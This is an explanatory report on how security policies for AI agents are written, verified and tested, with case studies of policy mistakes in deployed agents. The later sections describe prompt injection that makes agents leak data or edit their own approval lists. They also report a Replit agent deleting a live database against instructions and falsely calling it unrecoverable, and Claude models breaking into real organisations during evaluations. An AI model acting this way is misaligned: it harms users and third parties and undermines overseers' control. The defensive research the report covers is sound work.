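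| Kumar and colleagues | Ordinary access control | Rules that the researchers invented |
| *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* | Agents | Nothing; the study counts blocked runs |
| Wang, Poskitt and Sun | Agents | The benchmark's division of tasks into risky and safe |
| Xiao and colleagues | Agents | The researchers' judgement of each run |
| *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* | Agents | What users said they would allow |

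Only Kumar and colleagues had a complete set of intended rules, which was possible because their companies were fictional. Everyone else has to work from sentences, examples or opinions, and a sentence may not have a single correct translation into rules.

*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examined each clause of the policies in τ²-Bench, which tests customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. It found 17 places where a competent employee could defend more than one action. In some, the policy omits a situation or has a clause that does not quite cover it. In others, two clauses conflict, a clause relies on a term that the policy never defines, or the policy does not say whether the agent may apply two rules one after the other.

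For example, the airline's policy forbids changing the flights on its cheapest tickets but allows an upgrade to a better cabin, and customers with better tickets may change their flights. The policy does not specify whether a customer may upgrade first and then change the flight. An agent that allows this breaks no written rule but makes the ban on changes fairly pointless. Another clause lets the agent compensate a customer after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the booking. Agents took this to mean that a customer who keeps the booking gets nothing, but the benchmark expects the agent to pay. In two tasks that depend on this clause, only one run in 24 gave the expected result.

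Seven of the airline's 50 tasks depend on such an ambiguity. Three models completed 37% of their runs on these tasks and 51% on the others. Cao argues that greater difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap, because GPT-5, the best of the three on the other tasks, lost the most, falling from 64.5% to 32.1%. The other two models lost only about five points each, and with only seven tasks these averages are weak evidence, less convincing than the examples.

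The shop's policy also has two gaps, but they did no harm. For example, it does not specify whether a customer can cancel an order after changing it. The shop's software blocks such cancellations, so every agent behaves the same way. The software's developers therefore decided the rule, perhaps without knowing that the policy had left it open.

Hong and colleagues coded the airline's rules by hand, and Palumbo and colleagues translated them for FORGE. Anyone who turns an ambiguous clause into code has to choose a reading, which the monitor will enforce every time. A comparison with the benchmark's answers may count a reasonable reading as an error or accept one that the airline would have disagreed with.

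The benchmark's maintainers have since revised all seven tasks in a new version, τ³-Bench. They changed the customers' instructions or the expected answers but left the policy unchanged. In one revised task, the customer may upgrade and then change the flight, and in another the agent must refuse. Any single rule for both tasks would conflict with the benchmark in one of them. Cao recommends adding a sentence to the policy instead, which would settle the question for every task.

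## Checking a policy before it is used

Even after the bank has decided what its rules should mean, whoever writes them may make mistakes. Software can find some of these before the agent makes its first payment, including rules that contradict each other, rules that can never apply, and rules that violate a stated requirement. Unlike an attack test, such a check can cover every possible payment at once, but it can't find a requirement that nobody stated.

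### Rules that overlap

Progent, by Shi and colleagues, includes two tools for people who write policies. A type checker rejects conditions that do not fit their data, such as one that looks up the third item in an argument that is not a list. An overlap analyser checks whether two rules can apply to the same call. It uses Z3, a program that either finds values that satisfy a set of conditions or proves that none exist.

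Suppose the bank has these two rules:

```
allow  send_money  when { amount <= 500 }
forbid send_money  when { not (recipient in KNOWN) }
```

The analyser gives Z3 both conditions together. A payment of 200 to a stranger satisfies both, so the analyser warns the author that the rules overlap. The warning does not depend on the rules' priorities, but the monitor's decision does:

| Priorities | Warning | Payment of 200 to a stranger |
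| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | Yes | Blocked |
| Forbid rule higher | Yes | Blocked |
| Allow rule higher | Yes | Allowed |

The author therefore has to work out which rule takes precedence and whether it should. The warning would be more useful if it included the monitor's decision on an example payment.

Many overlaps are harmless, such as the one between the allow rules "pay the landlord" and "pay anyone up to 20". The analyser would warn about these too, because it compares every pair of rules for the same tool. Ten rules that all overlap would produce 45 warnings, and an author who has dismissed the first 40 will probably dismiss the rest.

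The analyser also misses the bank's most dangerous mistake. If the only rule is "allow `send_money` if the amount is at most 500", anyone can be the recipient, but the analyser gives no warning because there is no second rule for this one to overlap with.

### Rules that can never apply

Cedar, the policy language from AWS, comes with a tool that translates whole policies into formulas for a solver. According to *AutoCedar*, the tool can determine whether a policy allows anything at all, whether two policies allow exactly the same requests, and whether one policy allows only requests that another also allows. When either comparison fails, the tool returns a counterexample, a specific request on which the policies differ.

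Suppose an administrator wants to forbid payments over 1000 but types the comparison the wrong way round:

```
permit send_money when amount <= 500
forbid send_money when amount <= 1000
```

Both rules are valid, but in Cedar a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule, so the permit rule never has an effect. The solver can prove that this policy allows no payments. It can also compare a new version of a policy with the old one. If somebody accidentally raises the cap from 500 to 5000, the solver can find a payment, such as 501, that only the new version allows.

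These checks find contradictions, but a consistent policy can still be badly wrong. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* describes a system that ran Cedar's checks for conflicting rules and rules without effect, and had the model correct its rules when a check failed. The resulting hospital policy still blocked 98% of the ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a record.

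A consistent policy can also rely on false facts. In *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) present a policy language whose compiler also looks for requests that no branch of the policy covers. They point out that the compiler checks the decision but not the facts behind it, such as a classifier's score for how likely a message is to be an attack.

### A solver that looks for gaps

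A solver can do more if somebody states what the policy must never allow. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model writes the rules and Z3 searches them for violations. The model receives descriptions of the tools, examples of legitimate tasks and records of attacks. It writes rules about a fixed set of facts, each with only a few possible values. For example, the origin of an argument has six possible values, including "named by the user", "injected content" and "unknown".

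The number of combinations of facts is finite, so the solver can search all of them. It looks for any case where the policy's decision violates an assertion, a requirement that people fixed in advance. If it finds one, the model revises the rules and the solver searches again. When the solver finds no violations, an administrator reviews the policy before anyone uses it.

In a simplified version for the bank, a payment might have two facts: whether the amount is within the limit, and whether the recipient came from the customer, the payment history, a bill or an unknown source. That gives eight combinations. The bank's only assertion is "never pay a recipient taken from a bill":

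| Round | Rule the model proposes | Violation the solver finds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Allow payments within the limit | A payment within the limit to a recipient from a bill |
| 2 | Allow payments within the limit, unless the recipient came from a bill | None |

The policy passes in the second round, although it still allows payments to recipients from an unknown source. The solver cannot detect this because no assertion covers unknown sources, but the administrator may notice it.

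Once the agent is running, a monitor applies the approved rules, but a model still supplies some of the information the rules depend on, such as where an argument came from. If the model mistakes a forged account number for one the customer typed, the monitor applies a verified rule to incorrect information.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write policies over ten rounds, with human review, and tested them on attacks that had not been used in writing them. On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against any of the four agent models. Only 3% to 7% had succeeded without a defence, so the effect on legitimate work is more informative. The share of tasks that the agents completed when not under attack fell by 4 to 14 percentage points.

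They also tested several policies on AgentDyn, where agents more often have to act on details they find in outside data. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran the agent each time:

| Policy | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5, ten rounds, human review | 0.7% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, five rounds, no review | 0.7% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3.6-flash or MiniMax-M2.5, five rounds, no review | 0.4–0.7% | 28.3–31.7% |
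| Policy built from AgentDojo's tasks | 0% | 10.0% |

ActGov accepts a policy only after the solver finds no violations. All of these policies stopped nearly every attack, but the share of completed tasks ranged from 10% to 60%. The solver does not detect rules that are too strict, so even a policy that blocks every call would pass. Comparing the reviewed and unreviewed policies does not show how much human review helped, because the unreviewed ones also came from other models and had fewer rounds.

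The 60.0% may itself be optimistic. The figures for AgentDyn are consistent with a test on all 60 of the benchmark's user tasks, so the model had probably seen many of them, paired with other attacks, while it wrote the rules. Some of its rules also look tailored to the benchmark. One forbids the agent from reading the account balance while paying a bill unless the user's task calls for it, although a careful assistant might well check that there is enough money.

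### Code and conditions from the same request

In ActGov, people set the assertions before the model writes its rules. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a model writes both. Given a request in English, the model writes a policy as a Python function, the conditions the function must meet, and tests for it. A program called Nagini then tries to prove that the function always meets the conditions, and the model corrects its work if the proof fails.

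The proof shows that the code matches the conditions, but both came from the same reading of the request. Suppose the bank asks for "payments of up to 500 to people the customer has dealt with before". The model might take this to include anyone in the transaction history, even people who have only sent the customer money. The code, the conditions and the tests would all match, and the proof would succeed. A thief could then become an approved recipient by sending the customer a payment of 1.

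VeriGuard could prevent this with a step before the proof, in which a model lists ambiguities in the request and asks the user about them. If no user is available, a model chooses the most plausible reading. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is meaningful only if the user confirms that the conditions express what the user wants.

They tested VeriGuard on ASB, the benchmark with harmful tools, and compared it with a simpler defence in which a model reads each action and judges whether it complies with the policy. Without a defence, 50% to 64% of attacks succeeded, depending on the agent's model. With either defence, none did. The difference was in how many tasks the agent completed while under attack:

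| Agent's model | No defence | A model judges each action | VeriGuard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.1% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.1% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.0% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

VeriGuard clearly interferes less with legitimate work than the simpler defence. But this experiment cannot show that the proofs improve security. The researchers added VeriGuard's stages one at a time, and the attack success rate fell to zero before they added the proof.

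VeriGuard also made mistakes that its proofs did not prevent. On a benchmark of rules about what particular users may do on the web, it should have allowed 5% to 9% of the actions it blocked. In a test of access to hospital databases, it made no mistakes. The proof covers neither the conditions nor the model that fills in the function's arguments from the agent's actions, so the web errors could come from either.

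### Requirements that a reviewer approves

To detect a policy that is too strict, a check also needs to know what the policy must allow. The system in *AutoCedar* uses both kinds of requirement. Ordinary code splits an English document into sentences, and a model then writes each requirement as a statement in Cedar. A reviewer, who may be a person or another model, sees each statement in plain English next to the original sentence and approves or rejects it. From the approved statements, AutoCedar calculates a floor, which is the set of requests the policy must allow, and a ceiling, which is the set it may allow at most:

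```
floor ⊆ A(P) ⊆ ceiling
```

A model writes the policy only after this review. Suppose the reviewer has approved the bank's statements about amounts and recipients, but the model writes a policy that only caps the amount. The solver finds that the policy allows a payment of 200 to a stranger, which the ceiling forbids, and AutoCedar returns this example to the model with an instruction to tighten the policy. If the policy instead refused a payment of 450 to the named landlord, which the floor requires it to allow, AutoCedar would instruct the model to loosen it.

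This method catches the missing recipient because somebody approved a statement about recipients. It would not catch every gap, because AutoCedar checks only the actions the document mentions. If the bank's document does not mention `schedule_payment` and the model adds a rule that allows it, no check rejects the rule.

A wrong definition can also pass every later check. In the paper's example, a musician lets band members download tracks from an album. If the model records "band member" as a general role, members of any band can download the tracks. The statements and the policy would both use that definition, so the solver would find no difference between them. The reviewer has to notice the mistake when approving the definitions.

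In its main benchmark, AutoCedar received ready-made floors and ceilings, and its policies satisfied them in all 221 tasks, after about two attempts on average. The fuller feedback improved results modestly. On 100 of the tasks, a model succeeded on 94 with only the solver's ordinary output and on all 100 with the fuller feedback.

A more demanding test used 200 requirements written in English, each with a correct policy that the model could not see. AutoCedar's policy matched the correct one in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. Three runs did not finish. The other 19 policies passed all their checks but were wrong because the floor or ceiling was wrong. In 17 of them, the floor required the policy to allow something that the correct policy refuses.

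The paper warns that once a reviewer has approved a wrong statement, the verifier "will faithfully check the wrong boundary". Nobody has measured how often human reviewers would catch such statements. The evidence comes from ordinary access control, not from agents.

These checks compare the rules with different things:

| Check | What it compares the rules with |
| --- | --- |
| Progent's overlap analyser | Each other |
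| Cedar's static analysis | Each other, and a declared list of names |
| ActGov | Assertions that people fixed in advance |
| VeriGuard | Conditions that a model derived from the same request |
| AutoCedar | Statements that a reviewer approved |

None of the five checks compares the rules directly with the intended policy, so none can show even that a policy and its source text entail each other, a goal researchers have proposed. If everyone involved forgets that recipients matter, a policy that ignores recipients can pass all five.

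### Testing the tests

*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) presents a system that applies logical rules to tools and to the calls an agent makes to them. One rule stops an agent from reading database records and then posting an update to GitHub, even though each step would be allowed by itself. The rules gave the expected decision in all 20 test scenarios, but the researchers had designed the scenarios together with the rules, and they say the result only confirms that the program implements its specification.

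They point out that a decision can be wrong even though their rules always give the same one for the same facts. They recommend coverage tests, which exercise every rule at least once, and mutation tests, which introduce deliberate errors into the rules to check whether the tests detect them. They also recommend scenarios written by independent authors and formal statements of the most important requirements.

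They had already done something close to a mutation test. When they removed the checks on combinations of tools from one version of the policy, that version wrongly allowed 4 of the 20 scenarios. So if a developer deleted those checks by accident, running the scenarios would reveal the mistake.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, ran full mutation tests on the permissions of agents. They took ten systems in which several agents share the work, and each agent may use some tools but not others. In an airline's customer service system, for example, the agent that answers common questions must not change seat bookings. The researchers made 1,084 small changes to the ten systems, such as granting a forbidden tool or sending a request to the wrong agent, and checked whether four sets of tests noticed:

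| Set of tests | Faults that let a forbidden call through | Removed restrictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A random tenth of all the tests | 40% | 19% |
| One or two ordinary tasks per agent | 50% | 20% |
| Agents and tools near the start of the workflow | 56% | 28% |
| Every agent, tool, handover and restriction | 100% | 100% |

The ordinary tests missed about half of the faults that allow a forbidden call, because they rarely gave an agent a reason to try one. The last set contains a test for each of the 248 restrictions, such as a request that the question-answering agent change a seat. It detected every fault that was counted, but only because the researchers left out faults that none of these tests could detect. In this set-up, an agent still cannot use a tool after its restriction is removed, so the figures for removed restrictions are less alarming than they look.

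The three weaker sets are simple imitations of the tests developers write. Their results also depend on the agent, which ran on GPT-4.1 mini, an old and small model. Kahani and Bagherzadeh note that the weaker sets would detect none of these faults if an agent never tried a forbidden call by itself. A better-behaved model could therefore make a faulty policy look safer, as in attack tests.

A developer can avoid this problem by sending forbidden calls straight to the monitor, without a model. Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, tested a monitor for computer commands this way, and it decided correctly in all 61 cases of a fixed test table. Jing then made 50 deliberate changes to the monitor's decision code and reran these cases with some additional tests. Together, the tests detected 46 of the changes.

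The tests missed four changes. No test failed when the list of privileged commands lacked `su`, which switches to another user's account, and no test included a declared file path that passed through a link to another location. The third change affected how the monitor matches a file to a protected area. Whether the tests detected the fourth depended on which files were on the disk, and deleting one file raised the score from 92% to 94%.

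Jing also discovered that one round of tests could not test its rule, which was that an agent may act only on files it has declared in advance. The declarations in the test data came from the commands themselves, so they always matched and the rule could never block anything. A similar problem could arise in VeriGuard when a model derives the code and the conditions from the same request.

Researchers can also use mutation tests on the software that checks a policy. *Text2NGAC* (2026) describes a system in which models extract access rules from documents and a verifier looks for errors. The researchers damaged the extracted policies in eight ways, for example by deleting a permission or adding one that no sentence supported. This exposed a gap in the verifier, which they then fixed. The tests took about 18 seconds per dataset and needed no calls to a model.

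However, mutation testing only alters rules that exist. Suppose the bank's faulty rule, "allow `send_money` if the amount is at most 500", has two tests: the agent may pay the landlord 500 but not 501. These tests exercise the only rule, and at least one fails if somebody deletes it, raises the limit or changes "at most" to "less than". But neither test tries to pay a stranger, so they don't reveal that the rule allows it.

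A tester who has read the bank's one-sentence policy but not the rules would probably try paying a stranger early on. AutoCedar's evaluation included a test of roughly this kind for ordinary access control. It used 316 requests about systems for health records, course registration and conference management, and based the expected decisions on another team's annotations. AutoCedar's policies could express 270 of the requests and decided 268 of those correctly. When the same model wrote the policies directly, they could express 253 and decided 109 of those correctly. Nearly all of those errors came from the health records system, where the model had defined the resources and actions too broadly for the policy to make the distinctions the requirements called for.

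## Policy mistakes in deployed agents

Some commercial agents have had overly permissive security policies. In many known cases, an outside researcher found the mistake before the company or its customers did.

### Commands that needed no approval

Anthropic's Claude Code asks the user before running many commands that could send data to an unknown address. Anthropic also gave it a list of supposedly safe commands that it could run without asking, presumably to spare users some prompts. The list included `ping`, which tests whether another computer responds, and, according to daily.dev, three commands that look up internet addresses. All of them send requests over the network, and the requests can contain data from the user's computer. If a planted instruction hijacked the agent, the agent could use these commands to leak a secret key without asking the user.

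The security researcher J. Rehberger found the gap, and Anthropic fixed it in early June 2025 by taking the commands off the allowlist, according to Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, a post on Rehberger's blog. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, reprints the official description of the flaw, which gives the cause as an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands" and rates the severity as high.

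The fault was in the policy, because Claude Code applied the list exactly as Anthropic had written it. Anthropic had judged each command by its name, although the arguments could make a command dangerous. The mistake resembles a bank rule that allows `send_money` without restricting the recipient.

Anthropic made a similar mistake with websites. It approved all of huggingface.co, a site where people share AI models, in advance, so Claude Code could fetch any page there without asking. Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code* points out that the approval also covered pages an attacker controlled. Red Hat's *Claude Code*, a bug report from June 2026, rates the flaw as medium severity.

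The website rule dates from version 0.2.54 of Claude Code, so its mistake was already in the product when Anthropic corrected the list of commands in version 1.0.4. The mistake in the website rule seems to have stayed there for roughly another year.

### Outside text in ChatGPT's memory

ChatGPT can save information about a user, such as their preferences, and use it in later conversations. OpenAI presumably meant these memories to come from the user. But in 2024, Rehberger showed that a document or website could also create them through ChatGPT's Mac app. An instruction saved this way stayed in effect and made the app send all of the user's later conversations to an outside server.

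*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the failure to an incomplete policy and inadequate enforcement. Nothing prevented the app from saving outside text as a memory or limited which servers it could contact. Either restriction, properly enforced, would have protected the later conversations.

Saving outside text as a memory amounts to endorsing it without anyone's approval. Suppose the bank's assistant could save memories, and a forged bill made it store the attacker's account number as the landlord's. When the customer typed "pay my rent" a month later, the assistant would take the account number from memory. If the bank labeled memories as trusted, a rule that requires a trusted recipient would allow the payment. The forged bill would no longer be in the conversation, so even a careful check of that day's data would not find it.

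Rehberger found a related gap in Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph. Amp could run certain commands without approval, but it could also edit the file that listed them. An attacker could therefore plant an instruction that made Amp add a command to the list. Sourcegraph's original list may have been sensible, but no rule protected it from the agent's edits. Once an attacker had changed the list, a monitor that worked correctly would enforce the attacker's version.

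### Excess privilege in eleven attacks

The ChatGPT, Amp and `ping` cases are among eleven attacks that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses. For each one, the researchers name the security principles that the product violated. Their summary table and their descriptions of the attacks differ slightly:

| Principle violated | Attacks marked in the summary table | Further attacks in the descriptions |
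| --- | --- | --- |
| Secure information flow: secrets must not reach untrusted places | 11 | 0 |
| Least privilege: an agent gets only the permissions its task needs | 6 | 1 |
| Complete mediation: the monitor checks every request | 3 | 1 |
| Tamper resistance: attackers cannot change the monitor or policy | 2 | 1 |
| Allowance for human error | 2 | 0 |

Excess privilege therefore played a part in six of the eleven attacks, or seven if the ChatGPT case counts.

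Some of those seven cases involve a missing rule rather than a wrong one. Two concern Devin, an agent that develops software. In one, Devin could send secrets to any server, apparently because nobody had restricted where it could send data. This is a coverage gap in a product that allows actions by default. In the other, Devin had a testing tool that could make a service on its machine public. The developers did not limit which services the tool could expose, so an attacker could use it to expose all of Devin's files. The researchers suggest limiting the tool to a fixed range of services that the agent cannot change, but they admit that the right range may depend on the task.

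In another case, the user had loosened the policy. A researcher at the security company Zenity showed that a ticket in Jira, a program for tracking work, could make the code editor Cursor reveal passwords and keys. This worked only if the developer had switched off approval for Jira or let Cursor run everything automatically. Developers choose these settings, like "always allow" buttons, to get fewer interruptions, but the settings also let the agent read private files unrelated to the ticket.

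Five of the seven attacks look like policy faults, because they involve excess privilege and no request that the monitor missed. The other two involve both excess privilege and a missed request. One of these is the Cursor case, but a user who switches off approval changes the policy rather than breaking the monitor, so this classification is only a rough guide.

The share of seven in eleven is also weak evidence about agents in general. Ten of the eleven attacks come from Rehberger's blog, which is among the organisations behind the paper. Those ten show the weaknesses that one skilled person found in products of their own choosing.

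### The Replit database deletion

A boundary can also be wrong when there is no attacker. Replit's service lets people build software by describing what they want. In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted the live database of a customer, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

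Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, but adds that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. Lemkin's rule was therefore only text that the model was supposed to obey, like most rules in developers' instruction files.

Replit was responsible for the other boundary, between the agent and the live data. At the time, its apps used the same database for previews, testing and real customers, according to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, a German news report. The agent needed to change data while it built the app, so it could also change the live data. Lemkin had not known there was only one database. A rule such as "the agent may change test data but not live data" could not have solved this, because the monitor would have had no separate databases to tell apart.

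The loss was discovered immediately because a missing database is much easier to notice than a leaked one. The agent wrongly told Lemkin that the data was permanently lost, but he later recovered it.

Wang and colleagues give a more specific explanation in their survey of agent products, writing that the deletion "was traced to an over-broad sandbox configuration" that let the agent write to live resources during development. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, supported part of this when he confirmed that an agent in development had deleted live data, which he said should never be possible. But Masad's announced remedy was to give each app separate databases, which suggests a flaw in the service's design rather than a badly chosen setting. He also promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", as NDTV reported, so the company did not yet claim to have traced the cause.

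The source that Wang and colleagues cite cannot settle the matter. It is a Replit page about safe coding with agents, apparently posted on 15 May 2025, two months before the deletion. Plushcap, a site that catalogues company blogs, lists a Replit post on the subject with that date and the same length as the cited page. According to Plushcap's summary, Replit announced in the post that it was sandboxing its agent and introducing separate databases for development and live use. If the date is right, Replit had recognised the danger before Lemkin lost any data but had not yet removed it from all its customers' apps.

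Replit has since blocked the agent from modifying the live database, according to Replit's documentation. The agent can still delete a table from the development database, and Replit applies that deletion to the live database when the customer publishes the app. Before applying a change that could remove data, Replit warns the customer and waits for approval. The live data is much safer than before, but its safety still depends partly on the customer reading the warning.

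### Test environments connected to the internet

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its test environments were connected to the internet, although it had intended the models in them to have no internet access. These environments are not products, but the agents in them could harm outsiders in the same way as agents in products. In the tests, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Another company, Irregular, built the environments, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Claude models in these environments broke into the systems of three real organisations, and in the worst case reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

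Neither company had noticed the three cases. Anthropic began looking only in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and found them among 141,006 test runs. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed either, and Anthropic had not yet been able to reach the third.

The first search also missed an incident because it left out the relevant set of records. Anthropic reported this fourth incident in September. It had happened in January, about six months before either company knew that anything was wrong. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, including many from outside its cybersecurity tests, and found no other case as serious.

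The four incidents resulted from a policy fault, if "policy" includes the settings that determine what an agent can reach. The connection was open, so the models did not have to defeat any protection. The OpenAI incident resulted instead from incomplete enforcement of a correct restriction. OpenAI had blocked its agents' direct access to the internet, but the agents could still reach it through a shared service for downloading software, which made requests on their behalf.

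Anthropic could have found its mistake by trying to reach the internet from inside each environment before the tests began. The same idea, testing every restriction with a call that it should block, worked well in Kahani and Bagherzadeh's experiments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on the configuration alone. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. When it reviewed its own recent evaluations, it found more misconfigured sandboxes, although none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

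The models had also been told, falsely, that they had no internet access, so when they reached a real system, they could mistake it for part of the exercise. Anthropic now recommends telling a model "You should not access the internet", which remains a valid rule even if the connection is open by mistake.

The misconfiguration only partly explains what the models did. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It revised this view in September after finding that the models had tended to dismiss strong evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to cause harm to finish the task. A correct boundary matters most when a model behaves badly, and Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

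### Counting the mistakes

Public vulnerability records are the closest thing to an official list of such errors. The two records on Claude Code's lists of approved commands and websites both describe policy faults. Rashidi checked four other records that affect coding agents against the US national vulnerability database, and at least three of those describe enforcement faults:

| Product | What was wrong | Kind of fault |
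| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Commands that could send data out needed no approval | Policy |
| Claude Code | Every page on a website needed no approval | Policy |
| Claude Code | Code in a project could run before the user had agreed to trust the project | Enforcement |
| Claude Code | A project could send out data, including keys, before the user had agreed to trust it | Enforcement |
| runc, software on which many agent sandboxes rely | A program could get out of its container | Enforcement |
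| GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio | Command injection | Unclear |

These six records are not a representative sample. Four concern Claude Code, but that may only be because researchers examine it more closely or Anthropic discloses more of its flaws.

Counting all the records by their official type would not solve the problem, because the types can hide policy faults. MITRE's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025) names the faulty list in its title but classifies the flaw as command injection. That type normally means a programming bug in which a program failed to filter out characters with a special meaning. A count by type would therefore put Anthropic's wrong list among the programming bugs. The Copilot flaw is also classified as command injection, so its type alone does not show whether a rule was wrong.

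Vulnerability records also leave out mistakes by most of the people who write policies. The records cover products that many customers share, so a mistake in a vendor's default list can get a record. If a bank's administrator forgets to restrict who an agent can send to, the mistake affects only that bank, and outsiders may never hear of it. The records also omit rules that block too much, because people report them as a nuisance, if at all.

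Reports from users might fill some of these gaps. Rashidi describes a study of 290 public reports of misuse in 13 agent frameworks, which found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and constantly approving its actions. Rashidi also found a breakdown of the reports, including a count of misconfigurations, but was unable to confirm it from the study's abstract and left it out.

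Hacking contests are also a poor source of counts. Contestants at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, who win money for breaking into software, successfully attacked Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex. But the rules excluded any attack that needed the agent to run in an unsafe mode or without permission checks. Contestants could therefore win by exploiting a vendor's mistake, but not a user's decision to switch off approval, such as the one in the Jira case.

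Case reports are good evidence that experienced developers write rules that are too permissive, and that such rules can stay in use for months. They cannot provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many rules are in use or how many wrong ones remain undiscovered.
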